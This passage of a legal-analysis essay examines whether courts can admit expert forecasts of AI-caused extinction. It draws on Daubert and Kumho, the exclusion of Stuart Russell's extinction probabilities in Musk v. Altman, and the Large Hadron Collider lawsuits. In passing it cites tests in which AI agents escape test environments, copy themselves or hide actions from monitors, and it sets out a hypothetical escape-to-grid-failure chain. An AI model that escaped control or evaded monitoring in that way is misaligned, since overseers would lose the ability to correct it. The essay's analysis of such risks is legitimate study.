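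Coble won the argument, but the judges found the error harmless, meaning that it did not justify overturning his sentence, as they recalled in the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals' *Ramey, Ex Parte Ker'sean Olajuwa*. They also rejected his constitutional claim because Barefoot still bound them. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2011, according to SCOTUSblog's *Coble v. Texas*.

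### The five factors and the 3% forecast

Suppose a witness wants to tell a federal jury that AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, the median from the 2022 tournament. This forecast does slightly better on the five Daubert factors than psychiatric predictions of a murderer's future dangerousness. In 2000 the federal appeals judge Emilio Garza wrote that those predictions appeared to fail all five.

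The 3% estimate fails Daubert's testing factor because no observation made before the trial could have shown it to be wrong. But researchers can already test some of the claims behind it, such as the claim that an AI agent can break out of a test environment, copy itself to another machine or hide its actions from a monitor. A witness who reports the results of such tests has met this factor for those claims.

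Peer reviewers can check how the organisers recruited participants, worded the questions and calculated the medians, but not the 3% itself, because they could only compare it with their own guesses. By contrast, when a laboratory publishes an experiment on AI agents, reviewers can examine the set-up and another laboratory can repeat it.

The error-rate factor is harder to apply, because a 3% forecast is not proved wrong when the event doesn't happen. The proper measure is calibration over many forecasts, and no such record exists for extinction. The tournament's short-term results cannot fill that gap, so the forecast fails this factor too. In one respect it is worse than the testimony in Barefoot. A juror who learned that psychiatrists were wrong two times in three could at least discount Grigson's certainty, but would have no comparable basis for deciding whether to halve or double the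 3%.

Unlike Coons, the tournament's participants worked under standards. They all forecast the same precisely defined event and followed the same procedure. But no rule governed how they got from the evidence to a number. One might have multiplied the probabilities of several steps while another relied on intuition. Structured expert elicitation would add a rule for weighting the participants' numbers, but not for producing them.

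The last Daubert factor is general acceptance. A lawyer could point to the many AI researchers who put the risk above zero in surveys. Their answers show that the worry is common, but not that specialists accept any method of measuring the risk. The superforecasters disagreed sharply with the experts, and Narayanan and Kapoor reject estimating the risk at all. Experiments on AI agents have a better claim to acceptance, although specialists disagree about what the results imply outside the laboratory.

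### From test results to extinction

A judge may reject an expert's conclusion even if the expert can prove every testable step behind it. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *GE v Joiner* (1997), an electrician with lung cancer blamed PCBs, toxic chemicals used in electrical equipment. His experts relied in part on studies of infant mice that had received huge doses. The trial judge excluded their opinions, and the Supreme Court agreed that this was within the judge's power. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *General Elec. Co. v. Joiner*, the studies were too unlike the electrician's situation, and a judge need not accept an opinion that is connected to the data only by the expert's say-so.

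Before Joiner, judges understood that they were to examine an expert's method and not the conclusion. *Eleventh Circuit Affirms Exclusion of Expert Opinion Based on Unjustified Analogy* (2022), from the law firm Faegre Drinker, credits Joiner with softening that rule. As its title suggests, an expert who argues by analogy has to justify the analogy.

This is a serious obstacle for extinction forecasts. The evidence is strongest on what AI agents do in tests and weakest on how an escape could lead to the death of nearly everyone. Forecasters rely largely on analogies for that part, such as Tokson's comparison with invasive animals that wiped out other species. The witness would have to explain why an AI system resembles those animals in the ways that matter. Testimony that only describes the escapes is much easier to defend than testimony that also gives a 3% chance of extinction. In *Musk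 v. Altman*, the judge kept extinction probabilities from the jury when the AI researcher Stuart Russell was the expert.

Under Joiner, an appeals court overturns a trial judge's decision to admit or exclude expert evidence only for an abuse of discretion. Two federal judges could therefore reach opposite decisions about the same forecast, and both decisions could survive appeal.

The December 2023 amendment to Rule 702 makes admission somewhat harder, because the judge must now find that the opinion itself "reflects a reliable application" of the method. In Barefoot's case, a lower court had said that disagreements among the psychiatrists affected the weight of their testimony and not its admissibility, which is the kind of reasoning the amendment was meant to curb. The committee's notes also warn forensic experts not to claim 100% certainty, as Grigson did, when their method is subjective.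 A witness who says 3% is far more modest, but still implies more precision than the evidence supports. It would be more honest to give a range that included the superforecasters' 0.38%.

### How strictly should a judge apply the test?

On a strict reading, the Daubert test excludes extinction forecasts by design. The justices reasoned that a court must reach a quick and final judgment, while science can keep revising its conclusions. They accepted that judges would therefore sometimes keep genuine insights from juries. If a court shut down an AI company because of a mistaken forecast, evidence of the mistake might never emerge.

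But the justices were writing about judgments on past events, and a plaintiff who asks a court to prevent a future harm must rely on a prediction. California's Supreme Court recognised this problem in a 1981 murder case that the U.S. Supreme Court discussed in Barefoot. The California judges observed that when a statute requires a finding on whether someone is dangerous, an expert's prediction may be unreliable and still be the only evidence available. This is a good argument against excluding every forecast, but it does not make any particular forecast more accurate. In Barefoot's case, better evidence was available, since statistics predicted violence more reliably than psychiatrists did.

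*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) offers a looser reading. The Supreme Court extended the judge's duty to experts who rely on experience, such as engineers, and said that the five factors would not suit every field. The judge should instead check that the witness shows "the same level of intellectual rigor" in court as experts in the field show in their ordinary work. An AI forecaster could say that the tournament's participants met that standard when they produced the 3%, and that they did not produce it for a lawsuit. The second point would count in the forecast's favour, because when the Daubert case went back to the appeals court, the judges treated research done independently of litigation as a sign of reliability.

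Forecasters of extinction have no settled practice with which a judge could compare a witness's method. In the concurring opinion in the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals' *Billie Wayne Coble v. The State of Texas* (2010), three judges would have admitted Coons's testimony, partly because the defence had offered no book or witness to show that his experience-based method was inappropriate. By that reasoning, any forecaster with good credentials would qualify in a field with no agreed method, because there would be nothing to depart from. A federal appeals court had already criticised such an approach in a 1997 case about engineering testimony, because the experts with the least factual support would escape scrutiny most easily.

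Kumho does not require that result. The justices noted that acceptance within a field does not help if the field itself is unreliable, such as astrology. They also upheld the exclusion of testimony from an experienced tyre analyst who had judged by look and feel that a defect caused a blowout.

A judge could instead borrow standards from forecasting research and safety engineering. Forecasting researchers define their questions precisely, record the answers and score them. Safety engineers break an accident into steps and estimate each one from tests where they can. By those standards, an AI expert would have to set out the steps behind the 3%, disclose how AI experts have done on short-term questions and mention that superforecasters gave a much lower number. The expert would also have to admit that nobody has validated a method for producing the final figure.

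Kumho is therefore the better guide. It probably lets plaintiffs present the experiments and an expert's explanation of why the results are worrying, but it gives them little help in getting the 3% figure admitted. Judges often decide requests for injunctions without a jury, which makes Blackmun's fear that experts will overawe jurors less relevant. A judge deciding alone might admit the figure and give it almost no weight.

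### Mergers and lost profits

Courts routinely accept some forecasts. American law prohibits mergers that may substantially lessen competition, so judges regularly hear economists predict what prices two companies will charge if they combine. The economists know the current prices, can estimate how many customers would switch from one company to the other, and share a theory of how competing firms set prices. They can also check their methods against past mergers. Courts are warier of claims for the lost profits of a new business, but they allow them if the expert can point to similar businesses that did operate. In *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), California's Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of an expert who had compared a small dental-implant company with the largest companies in its industry and estimated its lost profits at from about $200 million to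 more than $1 billion. That ruling binds the trial judge in the San Francisco suit against the AI companies. An expert on extinction has no similar cases and no agreed theory. Merger forecasts share one weakness with predictions of violence. When a court blocks a merger, nobody finds out what prices would have been, just as nobody finds out whether an executed prisoner would have killed again, but economists can still learn from the many mergers that go ahead.

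## Musk v. Altman: extinction probabilities kept from a jury

In March 2026, a federal judge in California had to decide whether a jury could hear experts' estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and put $38 million into it in its early years. In 2024 he sued the company, its chief executive Sam Altman and others, claiming they had abandoned OpenAI's charitable mission in order to make money. His lawyers wanted the jury to hear from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard textbook on AI, who has warned for years that the technology could escape human control.

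OpenAI asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to exclude Russell's testimony. In its motion, OpenAI called him a "prominent AI doomer" with "dystopian" and "alarmist" views, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*. The Midas Project, a civil society group, accused OpenAI of a double standard because Altman and Russell had both signed a 2023 statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. OpenAI's lawyers also argued that worries about a race to build advanced AI were irrelevant to the case, although OpenAI warns of such a race in its own charter.

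The Midas Project had its own conflict with OpenAI, which had subpoenaed its communications during the lawsuit, but the charge of inconsistency is fair. The charge was still of little use to the judge, because Altman's signature gave neither a probability nor a method for estimating one. A company can also worry about extinction without thinking that jurors in a dispute over a charity should hear about it. Plaintiffs may be able to use executives' warnings against their companies, but the rules for that differ from those for expert testimony.

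### What the judge admitted and excluded

Russell's report offered four opinions. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), dated 25 March, Gonzalez Rogers admitted the first three and excluded the fourth:

1. AI is a powerful and transformative technology (admitted).
2. Without more investment and a better understanding of how AI works and how to control it, AI poses substantial risks of misuse, systemic effects and malfunction (admitted).
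3. Companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals or surpasses people at almost everything, despite the safety risks (admitted).
4. If nobody adequately addresses the risks of AI, they could become catastrophic (excluded).

The judge found Russell qualified to discuss AI's risks because he had studied AI for nearly fifty years. She considered it immaterial that he offered no opinion on OpenAI's safety practices. OpenAI complained that his third opinion rested on "nothing more than Russell's say-so" and an anonymous news article, but she accepted his long experience and his evidence of massive private investment in AI as support.

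The judge gave two grounds for excluding the fourth opinion. The first was hearsay, which is a statement made outside the courtroom and offered as proof that it is true. Russell's report cited other people's probabilities of human extinction, and Musk's side confirmed at a hearing that Russell did not adopt them as his own. She wrote that an expert cannot be "a conduit or transmitter for testimonial hearsay," quoting *United States v. Shih*, a 2023 appeals court decision.

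The second ground was Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if a danger such as unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value. Gonzalez Rogers found that such a danger substantially outweighed the value of the evidence here "to the extent it relies on unsupported assertions of such probabilities."

Neither ground is a finding that forecasts of AI catastrophe are unreliable science. OpenAI had asked for that finding, arguing that the fourth opinion was "speculative and unreliable", but the judge did not apply the Daubert factors to it. Citing the order as proof that courts reject such forecasts therefore overstates what the judge decided.

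### Where the numbers came from

The two sides described the probabilities differently. Local News Matters reported that, at the hearing on 13 March, OpenAI's lawyer said Russell had found a 1% to 3% risk each year over a ten-year period. Musk's lawyers gave no figure and said Russell had cited industry leaders' estimates simply to support his view that the risk existed.

The confusion may have arisen because the yearly figures are other people's totals spread over a decade. A constant risk of 1% a year adds up to about 10% over ten years (1 − 0.99^10), and 3% a year adds up to about 26%. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes Russell's pre-trial testimony of December 2025, in which he mentioned an estimate of 25% and said that many leading experts and executives were in the same range.

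The same testimony made the hearsay problem worse, because Russell said he could not tell where the widely quoted estimates came from. As far as he knew, the 25% was just one person's best guess. The defence in the Barefoot trial could at least ask Grigson how he had reached "one hundred percent", whereas OpenAI's lawyers could not have asked Russell anything useful about how someone else had reached 25%.

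Russell also made his own argument, which depends much less on the exact number. He thinks humanity would accept a risk of about 1 in 100 million a year, and he sees nothing in the experts' statements to suggest the real risk is anywhere near that low. An estimate of 1% a year is a million times his limit, so it could be a thousand times too high and his conclusion would still hold. The argument's weakness is that it asks developers to show that AI is safe. A legislature can impose that burden on an industry, but a plaintiff usually has to prove the danger.

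### Would Rule 703 have let the numbers in?

Experts often rely on hearsay. Rule 703 allows them to base an opinion on material that would be inadmissible on its own, if experts in the field would reasonably rely on that kind of material. The committee that drafted the rule gave the example of a doctor who makes a diagnosis from nurses' reports and X-rays. Gonzalez Rogers did not mention Rule 703 in her ruling on Russell.

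Rule 703 probably would not have allowed the jury to hear the probabilities. It lets an expert base an opinion on inadmissible material, but Russell had no opinion of his own about the probability for the other estimates to support. He would also have struggled to show that it was reasonable to rely on numbers whose origin he did not know. Even when reliance is reasonable, the side calling the expert may reveal otherwise inadmissible material to the jury only if its value in helping jurors assess the opinion substantially outweighs its prejudicial effect. That test is harder to meet than Rule 403, which favours admission unless the prejudice substantially outweighs the evidence's value.

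The rule better supports admitting the rest of Russell's fourth opinion. Russell did believe that AI could become catastrophic, and the judge could have let him say so and explain why from his own research, without giving any probabilities. Her two grounds for exclusion concern only the probabilities, but she excluded the whole opinion.

A proper survey would have a better chance of reaching the jury than a collection of remarks by famous people. The drafting committee also considered opinion polls, and wanted judges to examine the polling technique instead of arguing over whether the answers were hearsay. In a trademark case, for example, a survey expert can tell the jury that 40% of shoppers confused two brands, even if none of those shoppers testifies. A witness who could explain how AI Impacts chose its researchers and worded its questions would be in a much stronger position than Russell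 was.

The AI Impacts survey is only partly comparable to a trademark survey. In a trademark case, the court needs to know what shoppers believe. The AI Impacts survey shows what researchers believe about extinction, but a court assessing the danger needs to know whether they are right. A lawyer who offers the survey's 5% median as proof of the danger is relying on the opinions of more than a thousand experts who are not in court and whom the other side cannot question.

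*Shih* is also an imperfect source for the judge's rule about conduits because it was a criminal case, against an engineer accused of illegally exporting semiconductors to China. The US Constitution gives criminal defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. In the case law on that right, "testimonial" refers roughly to statements that people make to help a prosecution, such as answers to police questions about a past crime. The right does not apply in a civil case like Musk's, and estimates of the chance of extinction would not be testimonial anyway, because people don't make them to help a prosecution.

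The hearsay ground does not depend on *Shih*, because the ordinary hearsay rule also applies in civil cases. In *Dura Automotive v. CTS* (2002), a civil suit over polluted groundwater, another federal appeals court said that a scientist may not act as the mouthpiece of a scientist in a different specialty. Gonzalez Rogers was also consistent about absent authors. She excluded testimony quoting a Wall Street Journal article because no witness had written it, but allowed testimony about an Economist article written by two former OpenAI board members who were witnesses.

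California state courts, where the advocacy groups have sued the AI companies, apply a different hearsay rule. Since *People v. Sanchez* (2016), an expert there may relay the general background knowledge of a field but may not present hearsay about the facts of the case as true. A survey of AI researchers looks more like background knowledge, so hearsay may be less of an obstacle for those groups than it was for Musk. The judge could still exclude the survey's numbers as speculative.

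### The argument on 30 April

The gap between the judge's reasons and her ruling led to a dispute during the trial. For Russell's testimony, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, had prepared a slide that referred to the risk of a catastrophic event. OpenAI objected to the slide on 30 April, before the jury came in. According to Piedmont Exedra, Molo argued that the judge had barred only numerical estimates. She replied that Russell could not discuss a catastrophic or extinction event at all.

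NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) quotes more of the exchange. Molo protested that the risks were scientifically accepted and that "we all could die." Gonzalez Rogers answered that Russell could testify to "the risks I've found credible." She agreed that AI carried risks but said the trial was not about them, and that such a trial might take place "one day in a federal court in this country."

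The reasons in the March order support Molo's reading of it, although its result is consistent with the judge's. Her remark about credible risks could give the impression that she had examined and rejected the evidence for catastrophe. She had not done so in the order, and she probably meant the risks covered by the opinions she had admitted.

The best defence of the ruling is that the jury did not need to know the chance of extinction. It had to decide whether OpenAI had broken its charitable commitments and whether Musk had sued in time, and the answers would be the same whether the chance was 0.38% or 10%. The dangers of AI were relevant as background because they helped explain why the founders might have wanted a nonprofit, but Russell's first three opinions covered that. If he had given a number, OpenAI would have wanted to answer with the superforecasters' much lower one, and the lawyers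 could have spent days on a question the jury did not have to settle. Elsewhere in the order, Gonzalez Rogers refused to allow a "mini-trial" on several other side issues, including OpenAI's negotiations with two state attorneys general.

OpenAI's lawyer had also warned that jurors might start to worry about themselves and their families. A juror who fears that OpenAI will kill their children would struggle to judge calmly the date on which a filing deadline passed.

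Even with the ruling, the jury heard about extinction from Musk, who said that AI "could also kill everyone" when he explained why he had helped found OpenAI. The law has a reason to treat him differently from a scientist, because his motive mattered even if he was wrong about AI. But the jurors heard about extinction from a party who wanted billions of dollars, not from a scientist whom OpenAI could have cross-examined on the evidence.

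Russell testified on 4 May. SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI's Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial* reports that he spoke about discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation and chatbot users who spiral into psychosis, and said that the first company to develop artificial general intelligence would have a very big advantage. Even when he forecast an ordinary harm, saying he expected AI to take more jobs, opposing counsel objected that this was speculative and the judge asked to move on, according to live coverage by The Verge in AIChief's *Individual vs systemic risk*.

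### The verdict

On 18 May the jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it the same day (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The jurors found that Musk had known about the conduct he complained of since 2021, and the deadline for suing was three years (Capital Brief, *California jury sides with OpenAI, finds Musk claims filed too late*). They did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (The Decoder, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss*, 2026).

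In an appeal about the deadline for suing, the Ninth Circuit would have little reason to review the ruling on Russell. His testimony about extinction could not show when Musk learned of OpenAI's plans, so the court would probably treat even a mistaken exclusion as harmless error. Other trial judges may find Gonzalez Rogers's reasoning persuasive, but they do not have to follow it.

### A report that would meet the judge's objections

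Gonzalez Rogers did admit a debatable number from another of Musk's experts. Paul Wazzan, who calculated the damages, attributed 50% to 75% of OpenAI's value to Musk's contributions. She wrote that the issue was whether his method was unreliable or lacked sufficient facts, not whether she agreed with him. She found he had adequately explained the range, which he based partly on Musk's share of OpenAI's early funding. The estimate was Wazzan's own, and OpenAI's lawyers could question him about everything that went into it.

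An AI expert could follow the same pattern in a case where the size of the risk is actually in dispute. Take the earlier hypothetical forecast that an uncontrolled AI system will shut down a national power grid. A witness who only read out the panel's 5% would face the same objections as Russell. The witness should instead estimate each step and give reasons:

| Step | Witness's range | Main evidence |
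|---|---|---|
| Someone builds a capable enough system | 40–60% | Trends in tests of AI systems |
| The system escapes its developer's control | 20–40% | Logged escape attempts in tests, and real incidents |
| The escaped system brings down the grid | 10–25% | How utilities coped with past cyberattacks |

Multiplying the low ends gives 0.8%, and multiplying the high ends gives 6%. The report should give the source of every input so that the other side can check it, and it should explain why the witness rejects the sceptic's 0.4%. Surveys could still be used to check the result. If the median in a good survey fell far outside the witness's range, the witness would have to explain the difference.

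Witnesses may simply adopt a survey's number and present it as their own. To guard against this, the judge can ask which evidence would change the estimate, and by how much. A witness who has worked through the steps should be able to answer.

By requiring a personal estimate, the hearsay rule may also lead courts to rely on less accurate forecasts, since the tournament's median forecast was more accurate than the typical individual's. Structured expert elicitation could reduce this problem, because the analyst who ran it could defend the combined estimate in court as their own work. The other side could not question every member of the panel, but it could recalculate the result after leaving out any expert it distrusted.

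## The lawsuits over the Large Hadron Collider

Federal judges had already dealt with a suit to prevent human extinction when Gonzalez Rogers said that a trial about the dangers of AI might one day take place in a federal court. On 21 March 2008, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a machine near Geneva that sends beams of particles round a 27-kilometre underground ring and smashes them together. They thought the collisions might create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth. They also feared a magnetic monopole, a hypothetical particle that might set off a runaway reaction, and a "strangelet", a clump of exotic matter that would turn ordinary matter into more of itself.

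This suit and a German one that ended in 2010 are the closest precedents for an extinction forecast in court. No judge in either case decided whether the physics was right.

### No jurisdiction and no standing

Treaties shield CERN, the European laboratory that built the LHC, from lawsuits in Switzerland and France. Sancho and Wagner named it as a defendant in the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, but their case depended on US agencies' role in the project. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a "major Federal action" before going ahead. According to the court's decision, *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), the United States had paid $531 million towards the collider, less than a tenth of its cost, and had only a non-voting observer on CERN's council. Judge Helen Gillmor thought this was too little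 money and control to count as a major federal action, so she dismissed the case in September 2008 for lack of jurisdiction. She agreed that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists" but said it belonged in politics.

Even if the plaintiffs had won, they would only have forced a pause while the agencies wrote an environmental report, as law professor Johnson points out in *The Black Hole Case* (2009).

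Wagner appealed and lost again in August 2010, this time for lack of standing. To have standing in federal court, a plaintiff must show an injury, show that the defendant's conduct causes it, and show that a ruling would probably remedy it. Three Ninth Circuit judges wrote in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010) that an injury requires "some credible threat of harm" and that Wagner had only a speculative fear. He also failed the other two requirements, because CERN ran the collider and nobody had properly served it with the lawsuit. The decision is three pages long and has almost no value as precedent.

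The judges could not have judged whether Wagner's fear was "credible" or speculative without some view of the physics, but they cited no physicist and did not explain their view. They did have a brief from a group of physicists, including two Nobel laureates, who called the claim purely speculative, according to the Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009), which filed it.

The government's worse argument, as Tan recounts on a law review's blog, was that Sancho had alleged no injury personal to him, because the collider could affect him only by destroying the whole world. But his death would still be an injury to him if everyone else died too. The Ninth Circuit did not adopt the government's reasoning, and a court should not accept it from an AI company.

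A plaintiff who brought only a 3% extinction forecast to a federal court would risk the same result as Wagner. In 2009 the Supreme Court also rejected "probabilistic standing", the argument that an environmental group can sue because some of its many members will statistically suffer harm. Mank (2010), in *Summers v. Earth Island Institute*, expected that decision to have its greatest effect in the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, and favoured a "realistic threat" test instead. Proof that AI agents have already escaped their developer's control would help show such a threat. Causation would also be easier to show than it was for Wagner, since the plaintiff could sue the company that runs the system. A remedy would be harder to show, because an order against one developer would leave its rivals free to build the same thing. These rules apply in federal courts, and the San Francisco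 suit is in a state court.

A plaintiff who gets a hearing can win even when the feared harm is unlikely. Johnson found a 1946 case in which a railway in Kentucky feared a landslide and tried to stop a coal company from removing the pillars that held up its mine. The trial judge refused, partly because a landslide would kill someone only if a train was passing. The appeals court reversed that decision. It accepted that the odds were probably against a disaster but wrote that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". In that case, though, everyone understood how a landslide could hit a train.

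### The German demand for a coherent account

A German woman living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres from CERN, wanted Germany to use its CERN membership to limit the collider's energy to levels that older machines had already reached. She said that in the worst case the planet had less than five years left. After two administrative courts turned her down, she complained to Germany's constitutional court that the government was failing to protect her right to life. The court refused to take up the complaint on 18 February 2010 (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2010, 2 BvR 2502/08).

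Some of the rules it set out favour people who give warnings. The greater the potential loss of life, the lower the probability at which the state must act. If a scientific project might have an apocalyptic result, current science and technology must rule that result out for practical purposes. Where scientists discuss a catastrophe as a real possibility, or cannot fully exclude it, the state must take precautions, and must hold back if it is taking part in the project. Every citizen has to bear the risk that remains, which German nuclear law calls residual risk.

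The woman lost because she offered no "coherent account" of how the disaster would happen (the English wording is from *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world*, 2010). She had to engage with the arguments against her at a reasonable technical level, and it was not enough to distrust physics in general or challenge the government to prove her wrong. Some of her proposed mechanisms, such as an "atto-quasar", had never been published or even worked out in outline. The judges added that even the feared destruction of the Earth could not make up for the missing account, because otherwise anyone could block any research project by inventing a disaster to fit it.

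For AI, this is the most useful rule in either decision, because a court can use it to test a warning without settling the science. A forecast of AI catastrophe would do better under it than the collider complaint did. Published researchers discuss the danger, can describe the steps that could lead to it, and have observed some of the early steps in tests. A government would also struggle to say that science rules the danger out, given the questions the *Safety Report* left open. The step from an escape to extinction would again be the hardest to explain coherently.

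In Germany, a complainant who presents a coherent warning might still lose. The complainant must also show that the state has done nothing or that its measures are plainly inadequate, and the judges let the government weigh scientific disputes as long as it does so responsibly.

### The experiment that nature had already run

Physicists had an unusually good reply to the fear of black holes. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been hitting the Earth's atmosphere for billions of years, often with more energy than the LHC can produce. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, five physicists at CERN who reviewed the collider's safety in 2008, found no risk. They estimated, in a passage Johnson quotes, that cosmic rays hitting the Earth have already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes. A German safety summary from KIT, a university in Karlsruhe, estimates that the equivalent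 of more than ten trillion such experiments takes place across the universe every second.

This argument had a gap. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is nearly at rest, so whatever the collision creates keeps moving and might pass straight through the Earth. In the LHC, two beams meet head-on and their momentum largely cancels, so a black hole created there might stay inside the Earth.

Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano tried to close the gap in a long paper in 2008. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) describe it as three arguments, each of which matters only if the one before it fails. The first is that tiny black holes should evaporate almost at once. The second is that any that don't evaporate should keep an electric charge. Cosmic rays would have made charged black holes long ago and the Earth would have stopped them, so if they were dangerous, the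 Earth would already have been destroyed. The third argument covers black holes that are somehow both stable and neutral, and it relies on evidence from stars to show that they are safe.

Giddings and Mangano calculated how long a black hole made by the collider would take to consume the Earth, which depends on how many dimensions space has. In some scenarios it would take longer than the Sun will last, but in one it could take as little as 300,000 years. They therefore looked for stars dense enough to trap black holes made by cosmic rays, and found eight white dwarfs with the right mass, age and magnetic field. If dangerous black holes were possible, they should already have destroyed those stars.

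The LHC has run, with breaks, since 2010. This rules out the German complainant's worst case of five years, but it is little evidence against a black hole that needs 300,000 years to grow. The white dwarfs are much better evidence of safety than the collider's own record.

There is no evidence about AI comparable to the white dwarfs, because nobody can observe thousands of other planets where someone built AI more capable than people and check how many survived. Existing AI systems are more like the older colliders, whose safety record covers only the energies they reached. Physicists can also use theory to determine when a collision in space is equivalent to one in a tunnel, whereas AI researchers have no agreed way to determine when a weaker system is a good guide to a stronger one. The closest natural cases are probably Tokson's invasive species, but they are a loose comparison and not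 a reassuring one.

AI has no natural experiment, so plaintiffs cannot prove the danger from past cases, and developers cannot offer the argument that made the collider look safe. The German woman's proposed remedy carries over roughly. A regulator could limit new AI systems to the level of ability that has proved safe in earlier ones. But CERN's operators choose the energy before they switch on the beams, while AI developers often discover what a system can do only after they have trained it.

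### When the argument for safety may be wrong

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues point out that this is really the chance of catastrophe *if the report's argument is sound*. The authors may have used a wrong theory, left something out of their model or made a slip in their arithmetic. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

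P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The possibility of a flawed argument then contributes 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, to the overall risk. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes about one in a billion. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

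One in a thousand is not a harsh estimate of how often scientists get things wrong. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Physicists have also made serious mistakes when the stakes were high. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb overlooked a reaction in its fuel, and it exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight.

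An earlier collider in New York ran for five years before anyone noticed a gap in its safety case. The argument had treated the Earth's survival as evidence that planet-destroying disasters are rare, but observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however common such disasters are. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected for this and still put the risk below one in a trillion a year.

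*Probing the Improbable* applies the formula to the LHC. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, and the chance of a flaw in the safety case is one in 10,000, then the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought it overly bold to assume the chance was that low without a substantive argument, and they wanted more analysis before CERN went ahead.

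The formula's main weakness is that its result depends heavily on the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, which nobody knows. If that chance is one in a billion instead of one in a thousand, the total falls back to about one in a billion. Even if the argument about white dwarfs were mistaken, black holes would still have to form, fail to evaporate, lose their charge and grow quickly to be dangerous. The formula shows that a judge should not take the one in a billion literally, but it does not supply a better figure.

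In a talk at Oxford, Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Such extreme precision is of almost no use to a court, because the chance that a physicist has misunderstood something is so much larger.

One objection is that the same reasoning could be used to ban everything, since no one can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that without any plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out. The German requirement of a coherent account excludes much the same kind of claim in court.

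In AI cases, the formula matters most when a company claims that a risk is negligible. Suppose a developer's safety report estimates a one-in-a-million chance that its next model will cause a catastrophe. The science of testing AI is young, so a judge might allow a one-in-ten chance that the report is badly wrong, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. That would raise the estimate to about one in 10,000, a hundred times the company's figure. The adjustment changes the forecasts of worried experts much less, which *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) observes are "very far from tiny". If an expert's argument for 3% is flawed, the true figure could as easily be lower as higher.

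### Judging the physicists instead of the physics

A judge will usually be unable to tell whether a safety argument is flawed. Johnson spent far longer on the physics than a judge could and still did not feel able to say who was right. The usual legal tools did not help him. An experiment that proved the plaintiffs right would destroy the planet, and the views of most particle physicists could not settle a complaint that particle physicists had misjudged the risk. Cost-benefit analysis did not help either, because the result depended on guesses. Johnson changed two of them in a published calculation for the New York collider and turned a $100 million loss into a $1.1 billion gain.

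Johnson proposes that judges examine the forecasters instead. Courts are used to asking whether a witness has something to gain, has changed their story or is under pressure from colleagues. They can also order people to hand over documents and answer questions under oath. If the answers cast enough doubt on the forecasters, Johnson argues, a judge may find "serious questions" about safety, which can justify a temporary injunction under one common test.

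CERN's 2008 safety review was not independent. All five members of the safety group worked in CERN's own theory division. The group relied on the paper by Giddings and Mangano, but Mangano was one of the five, and CERN had already approved a visiting post for Giddings. Johnson says a drug company that tested its product this way would face a scandal.

The safety argument had also changed repeatedly. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, theorists showed that the LHC might if space had extra dimensions. In 2003 CERN argued that any black holes would evaporate. A respected physicist questioned this the following year, and by 2008 CERN was relying on arguments about cosmic rays and stars. The language also grew more confident. Giddings and Mangano found no risk "of any significance", the safety group found "no conceivable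 danger", and a CERN committee then said the work excluded any possibility of danger from black holes.

Johnson somewhat overstates the changes by saying that CERN abandoned the evaporation argument. In the account by Ord and colleagues, it remained the first of three arguments, and CERN added the other two in case it failed.

The evidence of group pressure is weaker. Johnson describes a talk at CERN in which John Ellis, of the safety group, asked whether anyone in the audience thought that tiny black holes would be stable, then joked that he was holding a laser. The remark could have discouraged dissent or just been a joke. The New York collider provides a better example of how insiders see risk. Four physicists, three of whom planned to do experiments there, calculated that under one set of assumptions the chance of catastrophe was below one in 5,000, and called this "a comfortable margin".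 They withdrew that judgment after a critic objected. One of the four, Frank Wilczek, later joined the physicists who filed a brief against Sancho and Wagner in Hawaii.

A conflict of interest gives a judge a reason to want an independent check, but it does not make a black hole more likely, or show that the calculation is wrong or how large the error might be. Johnson himself thought the odds of disaster were very slight. The proposal would work much better as a way to decide when to order an outside review than as a reason to shut down a project. The review could use two teams, as the physicist Francesco Calogero suggested, with one trying to assess the risk neutrally and the other trying to show that the experiment is dangerous.

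### AI insiders who warn and profit

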